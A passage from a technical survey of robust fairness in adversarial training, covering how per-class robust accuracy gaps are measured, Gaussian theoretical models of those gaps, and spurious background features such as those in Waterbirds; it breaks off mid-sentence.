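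The normalised standard deviation and the Gini coefficient measure spread relative to the average. If every class loses half its robust accuracy, neither changes. If every class gains 10 points, both improve, although the differences between classes stay the same. Zhao and colleagues reasonably use the normalised standard deviation as a combined measure of robustness and fairness, but a better value doesn't show that the differences between classes have shrunk.

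### Sampling noise

A test set is a sample, and the measured accuracy of a class varies with the images that happen to be in it. For a true robust accuracy a and n test images, the standard error is

√( a(1 − a) / n ).

When a class's robust accuracy is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.6 percentage points in CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, and 5 points in CIFAR-100, which has 100 per class.

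Taking the minimum makes the problem worse, because the lowest-scoring class is often one whose measured accuracy fell below its true accuracy by chance. Suppose all classes have a true robust accuracy of 50%. The lowest of 10 independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. The worst CIFAR-10 class would therefore appear about 2.4 points below its true accuracy, and the worst CIFAR-100 class about 12.5 points below. The best class would appear too high by the same amount, so the expected gap between best and worst is about 5 points for CIFAR-10 and 25 for CIFAR-100, even though all classes are equally robust. The average of the worst 10 CIFAR-100 classes would still be about 8.6 points too low.

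None of this explains the gap between cats and automobiles in the opening case, which was 50 points with a standard error of about 2. When one class is clearly the weakest, chance rarely changes which class comes last, and the minimum is almost unbiased. The bias is largest when the classes have similar accuracy, so it lowers the score most for a model that performs about equally well on all of them.

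Noise matters more when researchers compare training methods. In Zhao and colleagues' AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10, the method with the highest worst-class accuracy led the next by 1.5 points, which is about the standard error of either figure. Testing both models on the same images cancels some of the noise, but the amount depends on how often the models disagree.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) study this problem for ordinary performance measures in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They prove that the observed variance between K groups, calculated by dividing by K − 1, is too high on average by exactly the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, which a researcher can estimate and subtract. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, the range and every other disparity measure they tried were also too high. Their results also apply to robust accuracy because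 each image either survives the attack or doesn't.

Correcting the variance between classes for noise often changes it little. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the figures from Zhao and colleagues imply a standard deviation between classes of 16.8 points under PGD, which the correction lowers only to about 16.3. The minimum robust accuracy over the same 100 classes is much less reliable.

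Demographic groups can be far smaller than image classes. Lum and colleagues note that some combinations of race and gender in the Adult census data contain fewer than 50 people, so an accuracy estimate of 50% for such a group has a standard error of more than 7 percentage points. In their test on these data, uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate (the share of actual positives it identifies) differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero difference.

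Such intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the observed data. Lum and colleagues show that the bootstrap adds a second round of sampling noise, so correcting once isn't enough. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with 80% accuracy, and repeated this 1,000 times. With no correction or with one, the nominal 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero. When they subtracted both rounds of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

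Shah and colleagues use a cruder method that avoids resampling. They cover all classes at once with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its true value. The same calculation applied to robust accuracy at 95% confidence gives a margin of 5.5 points that holds for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, and about 20 points for all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. An auditor who cares mainly about the worst class can also split the test set, using one half to find the weakest class and the other to measure it. This removes the bias from picking a class that scored low by chance, but each half has a larger standard error.

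Robust accuracy also varies randomly between training runs. *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated standard adversarial training five times and tested each model with AutoAttack. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points for average robust accuracy and 1.3 points for the worst class. A larger test set would not remove this variation, so a comparison based on one run per method needs a larger difference to be convincing.

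### The floor effect

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a normally trained ResNet-18 had 94.6% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy under PGD was 0% in every class. The range and variance across classes were therefore zero, which made the model perfectly fair by those two measures. Its normalised standard deviation was undefined because the average was zero. Standard adversarial training raised worst-class robust accuracy to 21.0%, so every class gained at least 21 points, but it also created a large gap between classes.

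This is a floor effect, because accuracies can't differ much when they are all close to zero. It also complicates the evidence for a trade-off between robustness and fairness. Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with increasing perturbation budgets and attacked them with PGD at 16/255. As the training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, average robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 22.5% and the variance between classes rose from 0.0010 to 0.0128. They take the rising variance as a sign that fairness got worse. But with ten classes and an average of 3.5%, no class could have been above 35%, which limited the variance at the start. The normalised standard deviation, calculated from the same figures, fell from about 0.9 to 0.5, so by that measure fairness improved.

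The floor can also hide how much damage a stronger attack does. On CIFAR-100, replacing PGD with AutoAttack cut accuracy by fewer points for the worst 10% of classes than for the average in all 11 of Zhao and colleagues' robust ResNet-18 models. With standard adversarial training, for example, robust accuracy fell from 3.2% to 2.3% for the worst tenth and from 24.6% to 21.8% on average. But the worst classes had so little robust accuracy under PGD that their smaller drop was a 28% loss, compared with 11% for the average.

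A similar effect occurs at the top of the scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tian and colleagues' network had over 95% average robust accuracy, and its range was only 6 points.

### Losing ground and gaining more slowly

A widening gap sometimes does mean that a group's accuracy fell. Ma and colleagues also report per-class accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained at the same budgets and attacked with FGSM at 16/255. Going from the smallest training budget to the largest raised accuracy on ships from 34.2% to 62.4% and on horses from 39.9% to 51.4%, but lowered it on cats from 12.0% to 7.8% and on deer from 17.5% to 13.7%. FGSM is a weak attack and may have missed more adversarial examples in some networks than in others, so these figures need checking with a stronger one. Still, they show that a different training choice would have given cats higher accuracy under attack, a kind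 of harm that the lack of a gap in the normally trained network does not show.

The epoch at which training stops can determine which kind of gap appears. Wei and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them with PGD at 8/255. Around epochs 101 to 120, when average robustness was highest, raising the training budget above 8/255 made birds, cats and deer less robust while the strong classes improved. By epochs 181 to 200, a larger budget helped all the classes, mainly because it reduced overfitting. A single number for the gap can't distinguish these cases, so a study needs to report how each group's accuracy changed.

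### Mixing clean gaps with robust gaps

Tian and colleagues compare the clean accuracies of normally trained networks with the robust accuracies of adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the range across classes was 10.8 points for the normally trained networks and 52.8 for the adversarially trained ones, which they present as evidence that adversarial training makes class differences much larger. But the comparison changes both the training method and the quantity measured, so part of the increase comes from testing only the adversarially trained networks under attack.

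In Zhao and colleagues' figures, the normalised standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.035 after normal training and 0.118 after standard adversarial training, so the relative spread more than tripled. Comparing 0.035 with the 0.332 for robust accuracy under PGD would exaggerate the increase to ninefold, because it mixes clean accuracy with robust accuracy.

The opposite mistake is to attribute a gap in robust accuracy entirely to small margins. In the opening case, more than half of the difference between cats and automobiles came from images that the network misclassified even without an attack. Reporting each group's clean accuracy next to its robust accuracy prevents both mistakes.

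### Choosing the checkpoint

Training saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at successive epochs, and researchers must choose one to test. Wei and colleagues found that worst-class robust accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while the average changed by less than 1. In one run, epoch 108 had the highest average, 53.2%, with 23.5% on the worst class. Choosing by the average alone would have selected that checkpoint, although two epochs later worst-class accuracy was 4.6 points higher, at 28.1%, and the average was only 0.6 points lower, at 52.6%.

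Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues therefore choose the checkpoint with the best equally weighted combination of average and worst-class robustness. This rule is sensible if the images used to choose the checkpoint are separate from those used for the final score. Choosing by worst-class accuracy on the test set favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those images, so the reported figure is likely to be too high. Methods whose worst-class accuracy fluctuates more also gain more from this selection, even when every method follows the same rule.

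The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the training method. Wei and colleagues report that standard adversarial training has a worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack of 20.1% at the selected checkpoint and 15.5% at the last one. Testing one method at its best checkpoint and another at its last could therefore show a gap of more than 4 points even if the methods are identical.

Held-out images solve the problem only if there are enough of them. Wei and colleagues set aside 2% of the training images for a different purpose, deciding which checkpoints to include when averaging a model's weights. On CIFAR-10 that is 100 images per class, so a class with 20% accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, almost as large as the difference between epochs 108 and 110.

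## Theory: Gaussian models in which the classes are the groups

Every measured robustness gap has some error, because attacks miss some perturbations and test sets are samples. Mathematical models avoid both problems. If the inputs in each group follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the classifier is linear, each group's robust error has an exact formula. The formulas also show how much of a gap comes from the data and how much training adds.

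### Equal clean error, unequal robust error

Suppose members of group A lie on average 2 units on the correct side of a trained classifier's decision boundary, with a standard deviation of 1. Members of group B lie on average 4 units on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 2. Both averages are two standard deviations from the boundary, so 2.3% of each group falls on the wrong side.

An attacker with budget ε can also push across every member within ε of the boundary. A group with average distance m and standard deviation s therefore has

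robust error = Φ( (ε − m)/s )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Budget ε | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 points |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 points |
| 2 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 34.1 points |
| 3 | 84.1% | 30.9% | 53.3 points |

Group B is a copy of group A at twice the scale, so a budget of 1 raises B's error as much as a budget of 0.5 raises A's. Clean error is unaffected by scale because it depends only on the ratio m/s, which is 2 for both groups. A group can have lower clean error than another group but higher robust error. If A's average distance were 2.2, its clean error would be 1.4% and its robust error at a budget of 1 would be 11.5%, compared with 2.3% and 6.7% for B.

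A gap can therefore exist even if robust training does not cause it, and A and B could be any two groups. The theorems below cover the case where training determines the boundary and the groups are the classes on either side of it.

### When one class is more spread out

Xu and colleagues studied two equally common classes with different spreads. Each coordinate of an input has mean +η and standard deviation kσ in the wide class, with k greater than 1, and mean −η and standard deviation σ in the narrow class. Ordinary training picks the linear classifier with the lowest average clean error, and robust training picks the one with the lowest average robust error under an ℓ∞ attack. Both are idealised, since they find the exact minimum for the whole population.

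All the coordinates are alike, so both classifiers weight them equally and differ only in where they put the boundary. With one coordinate and σ = 1, the classifier predicts the wide class for inputs above −b, and the best b for clean error is

b(η) = η (k² + 1)/(k² − 1) − k √( 4η²/(k² − 1)² + 2 ln k/(k² − 1) ).

Robust training uses the same formula with η − ε in place of η, because an attack on a linear classifier moves each class centre ε towards the other class. Robust training is therefore equivalent to ordinary training on classes that are closer together.

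Xu and colleagues prove that b(η) rises with η, which means that robust training lowers b and moves the boundary towards the wide class. Clean error goes up in the wide class and down in the narrow one. (They also state that b stays positive after robust training. This can fail, but the result needs only that b falls.)

Their theorems cover only clean error, but the same boundaries also determine robust error. The table gives both errors for η = 2, k = 2 and ε = 0.5, calculated from their formulas.

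| Training | Clean error, wide | Clean error, narrow | Robust error, wide | Robust error, narrow | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.1% | 4.8% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| Robust | 14.9% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 7.8% | 14.6% |

The boundary moves from −0.34 to −0.08. Without the attack, the two classes are equally dense at the old boundary, so a small move would trade errors in one class for about as many in the other. The attack doubles the density of the narrow class there but raises that of the wide class by only 30%. Moving the boundary towards the wide class therefore removes more errors in the narrow class than it adds in the wide class.

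The average improves by only half a point, while the robustness gap grows from about 6 points to about 14 and the wide class ends up with more robust error than under ordinary training. This trade-off is unavoidable in the model because, when only the position of the boundary can change, any move helps one class and harms the other at every budget.

Real networks don't behave like the Gaussian model. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered robust error in all ten classes. The model suggests why a harder class might lose more clean accuracy, but it doesn't reproduce this shared gain in robustness.

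### A larger training budget

Ma and colleagues analyse robust error directly. Their model also has two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, but the classes may differ in frequency, and the training budget may differ from the test budget. Their main theorem is that the variance of robust accuracy between the classes rises with the training budget, provided that the training budget is no larger than the test budget and the class labelled −1 is at least as wide as the class labelled +1.

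Here are the robust errors for the same two classes as before, now with a fixed test budget of 1.5, calculated from their formulas:

| Training budget | Wide class | Narrow class | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7% | 43.6% | 38.7% | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 38.6% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 4.8 points |
| 1.0 | 44.8% | 23.0% | 33.9% | 21.7 points |
| 1.5 | 53.6% | 11.9% | 32.7% | 41.7 points |

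Most of the table supports the theorem. Raising the training budget from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the average error by 3.5 points but raises the wide class's error by 15 points. However, the first two rows contradict the theorem, because the gap shrinks from the first to the second even though every stated assumption holds.

This happens because, as with groups A and B, a narrow class loses more accuracy per unit of budget than a wide one, so after ordinary training a strong attack does more damage to the narrow class. Robust training then helps the weaker class at first. Ma and colleagues prove that one class's error falls while the other's rises, and conclude that the difference must grow. That follows only if the rising error is already the higher one. This condition always holds when the training budget is at least as large as the test budget, but they assume that the training budget is smaller.

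Their formulas also contain a quantity K that the main text describes only as a positive constant. It has a definite value:

K = d · ln( π₊σ₋ / (π₋σ₊) )

where d is the number of coordinates, π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the spreads are equal, K is positive only when class +1 is the more common class. Ma and colleagues' statement that class +1 has the lower error when the spreads are equal is thus a statement about class imbalance. If the classes are also equally common, K is zero and so is the gap, whatever the budget.

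*Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) repeats the confusion. It reuses the formulas, again calls K a positive constant, and states that the linear classifier "prefers the positive class". Training favours the majority class, but a reader who doesn't know how K is defined could think it favours one of two identical classes for no reason.

### Classes that are closer together

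In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) keep the wide and narrow classes but vary the distance between their centres. They prove that as the distance grows, the wide class's error and the difference between the two classes' errors both fall. They prove this for the clean error of the ordinary classifier and the robust error of the robust one, with equal budgets for training and testing.

In the running example, the class centres are 4 units apart. The gap between the classes is 7.3 points in clean error after ordinary training and 13.6 points in robust error after robust training at ε = 0.5. Moving the centres 6 units apart reduces these gaps to 1.6 and 3.6 points. Moving from the ordinary setting to the robust one therefore adds about 6 points to the gap when the classes are close and 2 when they are far apart. Lee and colleagues also prove this pattern for classes whose centres are far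 apart relative to their spread.

With two classes, however, distance can't explain which one does worse, because it is the same for both. In the model, unequal spread determines which class does worse, and with equal spreads the gap would be zero at any distance. Distance can explain why one class does worse only when there are at least three classes, since one may then have closer neighbours than the rest.

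Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, solve a Gaussian model for classifiers that divide a line into three intervals. If three equally common classes have centres at −2, 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier for clean error puts its boundaries at −1 and 1. The middle class then has a clean error of 31.7%, twice that of each neighbour, because its inputs can fall outside its interval on either side.

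At ε = 0.5, these boundaries give the middle class a robust error of 61.7% and each outer class 30.9%, for an average of 41.1%. Replacing them with a single boundary at 0 between the outer classes lowers the average to 37.8%, because the error in each outer class drops to 6.7%. The classifier with the lowest average robust error therefore never predicts the middle class, although that class is as common and as compact as the others.

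The change is also abrupt. As the budget passes about 0.41, the middle class's robust error under the best classifier jumps from about 56% to 100%. Dobriban and colleagues explain that an attacker can push every input out of an interval narrower than 2ε. Such an interval adds no robust accuracy for its own class and leaves less room for the neighbouring classes, so the best classifier either widens it or removes it. Dobriban and colleagues also expect similar jumps in other problems with several classes.

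### When one class is rare

Unequal class frequencies can produce a gap even when the classes have the same spread. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for two such classes under an ℓ2 attack, the classifier with the lowest average robust error is linear. The result covers all possible classifiers, so even a deep network trained on unlimited data could not achieve a lower average robust error on these data.

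Put the class centres at −m and +m, with a standard deviation of 1, and let the class at +m make up a share π of the population. The best boundary is at

c = ln( (1 − π)/π ) / ( 2(m − ε) ).

When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the boundary stays halfway between them for every attack budget ε. Otherwise the boundary lies nearer the rare class, and a larger ε moves it further in that direction. An input near the middle is ambiguous, so its label depends on the class frequencies. The attack brings the classes closer together, so more inputs are ambiguous and the frequencies matter more.

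Dobriban and colleagues plot the case with m = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Robust training moves the boundary from 0.69 to 1.39, beyond the centre of the minority class. By their formulas, the minority's robust error rises from 58% to 81% and its clean error from 38% to 65%. The majority's robust error falls from 12% to 3%, so average robust error falls from 20.8% to 18.6%.

In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) found that a moderate class imbalance can raise the average clean error of robust training when the budget is large enough. Imbalance has the opposite effect on ordinary training, because guessing the majority is right more often. In the example, the average clean error of ordinary training is 15.9% for equally common classes and 11.2% for the 20:80 mix. At ε = 0.75, the best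 robust classifier has an average clean error of 15.9% on the balanced mix and 19.2% on the 20:80 mix, where it misclassifies 96% of the minority even without an attack.

### Direction and norm

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, extend the analysis to any class centres, any covariance matrix shared by both classes, and any ℓp attack. Their theorems concern clean error only. Let Δ be the difference between the class centres, and let ρ be the number of majority examples per minority example. The clean errors are

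ordinary training: Φ( −r/2 ± (ln ρ)/r )

robust training: Φ( −⟨v, Δ⟩/(2s) ± (ln ρ)/s )

with the plus sign for the minority and the minus sign for the majority. Here v is the vector of weights that robust training chooses. The quantity r is the distance between the class centres along the ordinary classifier's direction, measured in standard deviations, and s is the distance along the robust classifier's direction that remains after the attack has moved the classes together.

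The first term in each formula depends on the classifier's direction. Ordinary training picks the direction that separates the clean classes best, so any other direction raises the clean error of both classes. If the classes are equally common, this is the only effect, and both lose the same amount of accuracy. For an ℓ∞ attack, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues bound this loss by a multiple of ε² when the budget ε is small.

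The second term depends on the norm, the length of the weight vector before rescaling. Hu and colleagues prove that s is always smaller than r. Dividing ln ρ by a smaller number increases the shift towards the minority, which raises the minority's clean error and lowers the majority's. When one class is rarer, the difference in clean accuracy between the classes is therefore always larger after robust training. The extra difference grows with the imbalance, as long as the minority's clean error stays below 50%.

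Hu and colleagues also report errors in Ma and colleagues' proof of a separate result, that when the spreads are equal, robust training gives a larger variance in robust accuracy than ordinary training. The conclusion is right despite the faulty proof, because ordinary training is robust training with a budget of zero, and the gap grows steadily with the training budget when the spreads are equal and the frequencies are not.

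### A worked example with 52 coordinates

Hu and colleagues illustrate the two effects using inputs with 52 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four strong coordinates have mean +1 in the minority class and −1 in the majority class. The other 48 are weak, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. The majority class is e² (about 7.4) times as common as the minority. The attacker can move every coordinate by up to 0.75, which is enough to reverse the sign of the mean in a weak coordinate but not in a strong one.

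Hu and colleagues report clean errors for this example. The robust errors below are a calculation from their formulas for the two classifiers.

The ordinary classifier, scaled so that its weight vector has length 1, gives each strong coordinate a weight of 0.25 and each weak one 0.125. The minority's centre is 3.75 standard deviations from the boundary and the majority's is 4.25, so clean error is close to zero in both classes. But the weights add up to 7, so an attack that moves every coordinate by 0.75 changes the score by 5.25. This moves both centres across the boundary, so the robust error is Φ(1.5) = 93.3% for the minority and Φ(1) = 84.1% for the majority.

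The robust classifier gives the weak coordinates zero weight and each strong one a weight of 0.5. The weights now add up to 2, so the attack changes the score by only 1.5. The class centres have scores of +2 and −2, and the imbalance shifts the boundary by 2, to the minority's centre. Half of the minority is therefore on the wrong side before any attack, and its robust error is again Φ(1.5) = 93.3%. The majority's centre is 4 from the boundary, so its robust error is Φ(−2.5) = 0.6%.

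| Classifier | Clean error, minority | Clean error, majority | Robust error, minority | Robust error, majority | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 93.3% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Robust training | 50.0% | under 0.1% | 93.3% | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Always predict the majority | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Strong coordinates, boundary halfway | 2.3% | 2.3% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

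Robust training cuts average robust error from 85.2% to 11.7%, but all of the improvement is in the majority class. The minority class is as vulnerable as before, and its clean error has risen from almost zero to 50%. A classifier that ignored its input and always predicted the majority class would have an average robust error only 0.2 points higher.

The exact tie at 93.3% is a coincidence of the numbers, since whether robust training helps or hurts a rare class depends on how rare the class is. If the majority were e (about 2.7) times as common as the minority, robust training would lower the minority's robust error from 91.5% to 69.1%. If it were e³ (about 20) times as common, robust training would raise that error from 94.8% to 99.4%.

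The minority's robust error is 93.3% because the robust classifier minimises an average in which the minority counts for only 12%. The attack doesn't make such a high error unavoidable. The classifier in the last row of the table has the same weights, but its boundary is halfway between the classes, and each class has a robust error of 30.9% and a clean error of 2.3%. No linear classifier has a lower worst-class robust error here, because this one has the lowest average robust error for equally common classes, and the worst class's error can't be lower than that average.

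### Heavier tails reverse the result

Hu and colleagues also replace the normal distribution with the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. This changes how imbalance affects clean error.

With Cauchy classes, the ratio of the two densities approaches 1 far from the centres, so a common enough majority is the better guess everywhere. Both ordinary and robust training then label every input as the majority class. The minority's clean error is 100% in both cases, so robust training adds nothing to the gap. This doesn't happen with Gaussian classes of equal spread, because inputs far enough out on the minority's side are more likely to come from the minority, however rare it is.

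When the centres are far apart relative to the imbalance, robust training narrows the gap in clean error. In one example, two Cauchy classes with a scale of 1 have centres at −5 and +5, and the majority, at −5, is twice as common as the minority. The boundary with the lowest average clean error is at 0.89. Robust training at ε = 2.5 moves the boundary to 0.50, away from the minority, and the gap in clean error falls from 2.3 points to 1.2. The robustness gap also falls, from 8.6 points to 4.5, although Hu and colleagues' theorem covers only clean error.

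With Gaussian classes, the boundary's shift from the midpoint is inversely proportional to the distance between the centres, so an attack that halves the distance doubles the shift. With Cauchy classes that are far apart, the shift is roughly proportional to the distance, so the same attack roughly halves the shift.

The Gaussian model may therefore wrongly predict what robust training will do to a rare class in real data. Hu and colleagues found that their MNIST results followed the Gaussian prediction, but their CIFAR-10 results departed from it at high imbalance. They suspect that heavier tails explain the difference.

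### What linear models with unlimited data leave out

For Gaussian classes with equal spread, restricting the classifier to be linear does not increase error under the ℓ2 attacks that Dobriban and colleagues study. For classes with unequal spread, as in the theorems of Xu, Ma and Lee and their colleagues, this restriction can create the whole gap between the classes' robust errors. For example, the wide and narrow classes from the running example can be extended to 3,072 coordinates per input, as in a CIFAR-10 image. If η and ε are also divided by the square root of 3,072, the best linear classifiers have exactly the same errors as before, including 21.5% and 7.8% under attack.

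A simple nonlinear classifier does far better by predicting the wide class whenever an input's Euclidean length exceeds 80. Narrow-class inputs almost always have lengths within a few units of 55, and wide-class inputs within a few units of 111. The attack can change the length by at most 0.5, so this classifier has almost no clean or robust error in either class. The theorems are correct about linear classifiers, but they don't show that unequal spread makes a gap unavoidable for a neural network.

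The models also assume that the classes overlap, so any classifier must misclassify some inputs, and training determines which classes those inputs come from. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in standard image benchmarks are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, the gaps in networks trained on those images aren't forced by the data, as the gaps in the Gaussian theorems are, and must result at least partly from the training method, the network or the limited number of examples.

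*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) examines the Gaussian model when training data is limited, with the number of examples growing in proportion to the number of coordinates. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) credits that work with finding a threshold in the ratio of examples to coordinates at which the classes become "robustly separable", meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right under attack. Minimising average training error then no longer requires giving up accuracy on any class, so a gap between classes on new inputs would need another cause. A rare class might do worse because it has fewer training examples.

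*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) studies the worst class without assuming a distribution. It records a classifier's mistakes under attack in a confusion matrix, in which each column shows how often inputs from one class receive each wrong label. Each column sums to that class's robust error, so the largest column sum is the worst-class robust error, and the paper looks for upper bounds on it. Such bounds can apply to neural networks, but unlike the Gaussian formulas, they don't show which property of the data makes one class worse than another.

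## Theory: groups in which a misleading feature points the wrong way

In the Gaussian models, the groups are the classes. But robust accuracy can also differ between groups within a class if the classifier relies on a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the label in most of the data but has no bearing on which label is correct.

The backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset are such a feature. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests or of oceans and lakes. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds of each type have the matching background. Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, list the 4,795 training images by group:

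| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly and get every image in the two mismatched groups wrong. Grouping by class would hide this failure, because accuracy would be 95% on both landbirds and waterbirds. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on each background, so the mismatched groups are large enough to measure. They usually have the lowest accuracy, though *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, a 2024 paper on the same kind of data, notes that the worst group is not always a minority.

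### How an attack can make a spurious feature useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, ask whether adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features. They start with linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The number is a weighted sum of core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but provide no further information about the number, so ordinary training with unlimited data gives them zero weight.

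As with a linear classifier, an attacker with an ℓp budget of ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For Gaussian inputs, Moayeri and colleagues show that the average worst-case squared error is

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where σ² is the model's mean squared error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. Training therefore has a reason to accept a larger σ if this makes ‖θ‖_q small enough.

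Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The number to predict is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature, and another puts 0.5 on each. Their clean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.06. The formula gives these worst-case errors for ε = 0.5:

| Attack | ‖θ‖_q, core only | ‖θ‖_q, both features | Error, core only | Error, both features |
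|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

An ℓ1 attacker does best by using the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so halving that weight halves the damage. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between the features, which also favours the second model. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by the full ε, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce the damage. The last row is an exception because the spurious feature takes values three times as large, so a third of the weight gives the same contribution and a shift of ε disturbs it less.

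Neither of these two models is optimal. Moayeri and colleagues minimised the formula numerically for two core and three spurious features and found the same pattern. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the optimal model relied more on the spurious features as the budget grew. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it relied on them only when they had a larger scale than the core features. For large ℓ1 budgets, the optimal weights become nearly equal, so the spurious features' share of the squared weights approaches 60%, since they are three of the five features.

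If the correlation falls from 0.9 to zero in new data, the clean error of the model that uses both features rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.01.

### Backgrounds in trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether image classifiers behave like the regression, using 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with ℓ2 attacks and ten with ℓ∞ attacks. For Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained only a new final layer. They then measured the gap in clean accuracy between matched and mismatched backgrounds, and compared it with the gap for an ordinarily trained network of the same size. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

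Another test used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. When random backgrounds replaced those from the object's own class, nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks and five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network. A ResNet50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary one.

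That network was also much less accurate on ImageNet, at 56.1% against 75.8%, so some of its extra loss could come from being a worse classifier. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divide accuracy on altered images by accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was about the same for all networks on images with added noise or blur, which affects objects and backgrounds alike. It was lower for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. This makes general weakness a less likely explanation, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so the background may not be the only cause of the lower ratio.

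The evidence is fairly strong for ℓ2 training and weak for ℓ∞ training, where five or six networks out of ten is close to what we would expect with no effect. In a further test with wider networks, some ℓ∞ models seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the ordinary model did. Moayeri and colleagues say that their theory cannot explain this. Ordinary training in the regression already gives the spurious features no weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce it.

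### When the correlation persists

A spurious feature can improve accuracy under attack if it is still correlated with the label at test time. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a colour cast. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the rest in each group the opposite colour. They trained ResNet18 networks without adversarial training and attacked them on test images with the same mix of colours. Average accuracy under attack rose as the link between colour and class grew stronger, and it rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. Changing brightness instead of colour had a similar effect.

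The size of the colour shift may explain much of this. The shift was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64/255, so an attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could undo only an eighth of it. The colour therefore remains a good clue to which group of five classes an image comes from.

But these results are averages, so they don't show robust accuracy on the images with the wrong colour, which made up 5% of the data at the strongest setting. If robust accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the majority and fell from 40% to 10% on this minority, the average would rise from 40% to 57.5%.

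### When ℓ∞ perturbations help the minority

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use a classification model in which the core feature is noisy, so even ordinary training relies partly on the spurious one. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is normally distributed around yμ₁. The spurious feature is centred on yμ₂ with probability ζ and on −yμ₂ otherwise, so ζ measures the strength of the correlation and equals 0.95 in Waterbirds. How easily a classifier can read each feature depends on its separability,

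m₁ = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹μ₁ and m₂ = μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹μ₂

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the features' covariance matrices. For a feature with one coordinate, this is the square of the mean measured in standard deviations.

Adversarial training changes the model and the perturbations together at every step, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, perturb each training example once against that classifier, and then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers' clean accuracy on a test set in which all the groups are equally large. The first classifier's accuracy is

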